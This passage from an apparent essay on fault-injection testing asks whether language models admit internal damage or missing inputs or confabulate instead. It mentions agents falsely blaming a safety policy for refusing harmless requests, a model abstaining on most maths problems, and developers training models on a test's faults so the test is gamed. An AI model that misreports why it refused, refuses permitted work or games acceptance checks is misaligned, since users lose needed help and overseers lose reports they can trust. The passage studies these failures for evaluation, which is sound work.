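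When a model reports that it cannot answer, the cause it gives must be correct. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) makes tools return empty or incomplete results with a success code, then audits how agents explain their refusals of harmless requests. A reply that wrongly attributes a missing customer record to a safety policy would send the user to the wrong department. Testers should also put the same questions to the intact model, because otherwise a model that always claimed to be broken would get a perfect score.

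Parts of this test already exist. Injecting faults is an old practice in dependable computing, and some companies do it to their live services. OpenAI's tests with disabled browsers and missing images come closest to measuring an admission rate, but they remove tools and inputs, not parts of the model. Kraishan measures whether agents notice a tool failure separately from whether they recover. Huang and colleagues' program, LLMFI, can inject faults at chosen points inside a running model, but they scored the accuracy of the output. Nobody seems to have published an admission rate for damage inside a model, although the tools to measure one are available.

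The score would depend on which components testers disable and how. As the contract example showed, a model may confabulate when a head's output is replaced with zeros but abstain when it is replaced with the head's average output. Testers should try several replacements and also disable backup components, or they may measure the side effects of one method.

### Objections

Needless refusals are the most immediate drawback. The model that abstained on 91.3% of maths problems would be useless as a tutor, however rarely it gave a wrong answer. Refusing can also do harm, because an agent that stops halfway through a series of payments may leave the accounts in a worse state than before. A safe fallback would have to undo the first steps or hand the job to someone else.

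*Honesty over Accuracy* suggests reducing this drawback by having the software pass the question to another model, or ask the same one again, when a model abstains. This makes sense when the question is merely hard. But if the contract never arrived, no model can find the answer in it, and each further attempt gives a model another chance to guess. The software should try again after an "I don't know" but stop when a model reports that the document is missing, which is another reason to train models to distinguish between the two.

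Checks also take money and time. Ten samples for semantic entropy take about ten times as much computation as one answer, and a comparison without the input roughly doubles the computation. An attachment check takes almost none, and hourly test questions add little to the load of a busy service. It is reasonable to use these two lighter checks everywhere and reserve the heavier ones for decisions such as a diagnosis or a large payment.

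Engineers could make models tolerate faults, so that users need no warning until the spare capacity runs out. But as with self-repair after ablation, users may get no sign that it is running out. Avižienis and colleagues describe systems that signal a "degraded mode" while still providing reduced service. Engineers might detect such a decline in a language model before users notice it by testing the model on questions with known answers that are harder than users' typical requests.

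The most serious objection is that monitors may detect only the damage their designers expected. For example, the add-on that Izawa and colleagues trained to report quantization was unreliable for quantization methods absent from its training. An acceptance test could encourage the same weakness if developers trained their models on the faults in the test. Testers can guard against this by keeping some kinds of damage secret and changing them between releases, but they can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. External checks of the result are less exposed to this problem because they can catch an error, such as a wrong city in a test contract, without identifying its cause.
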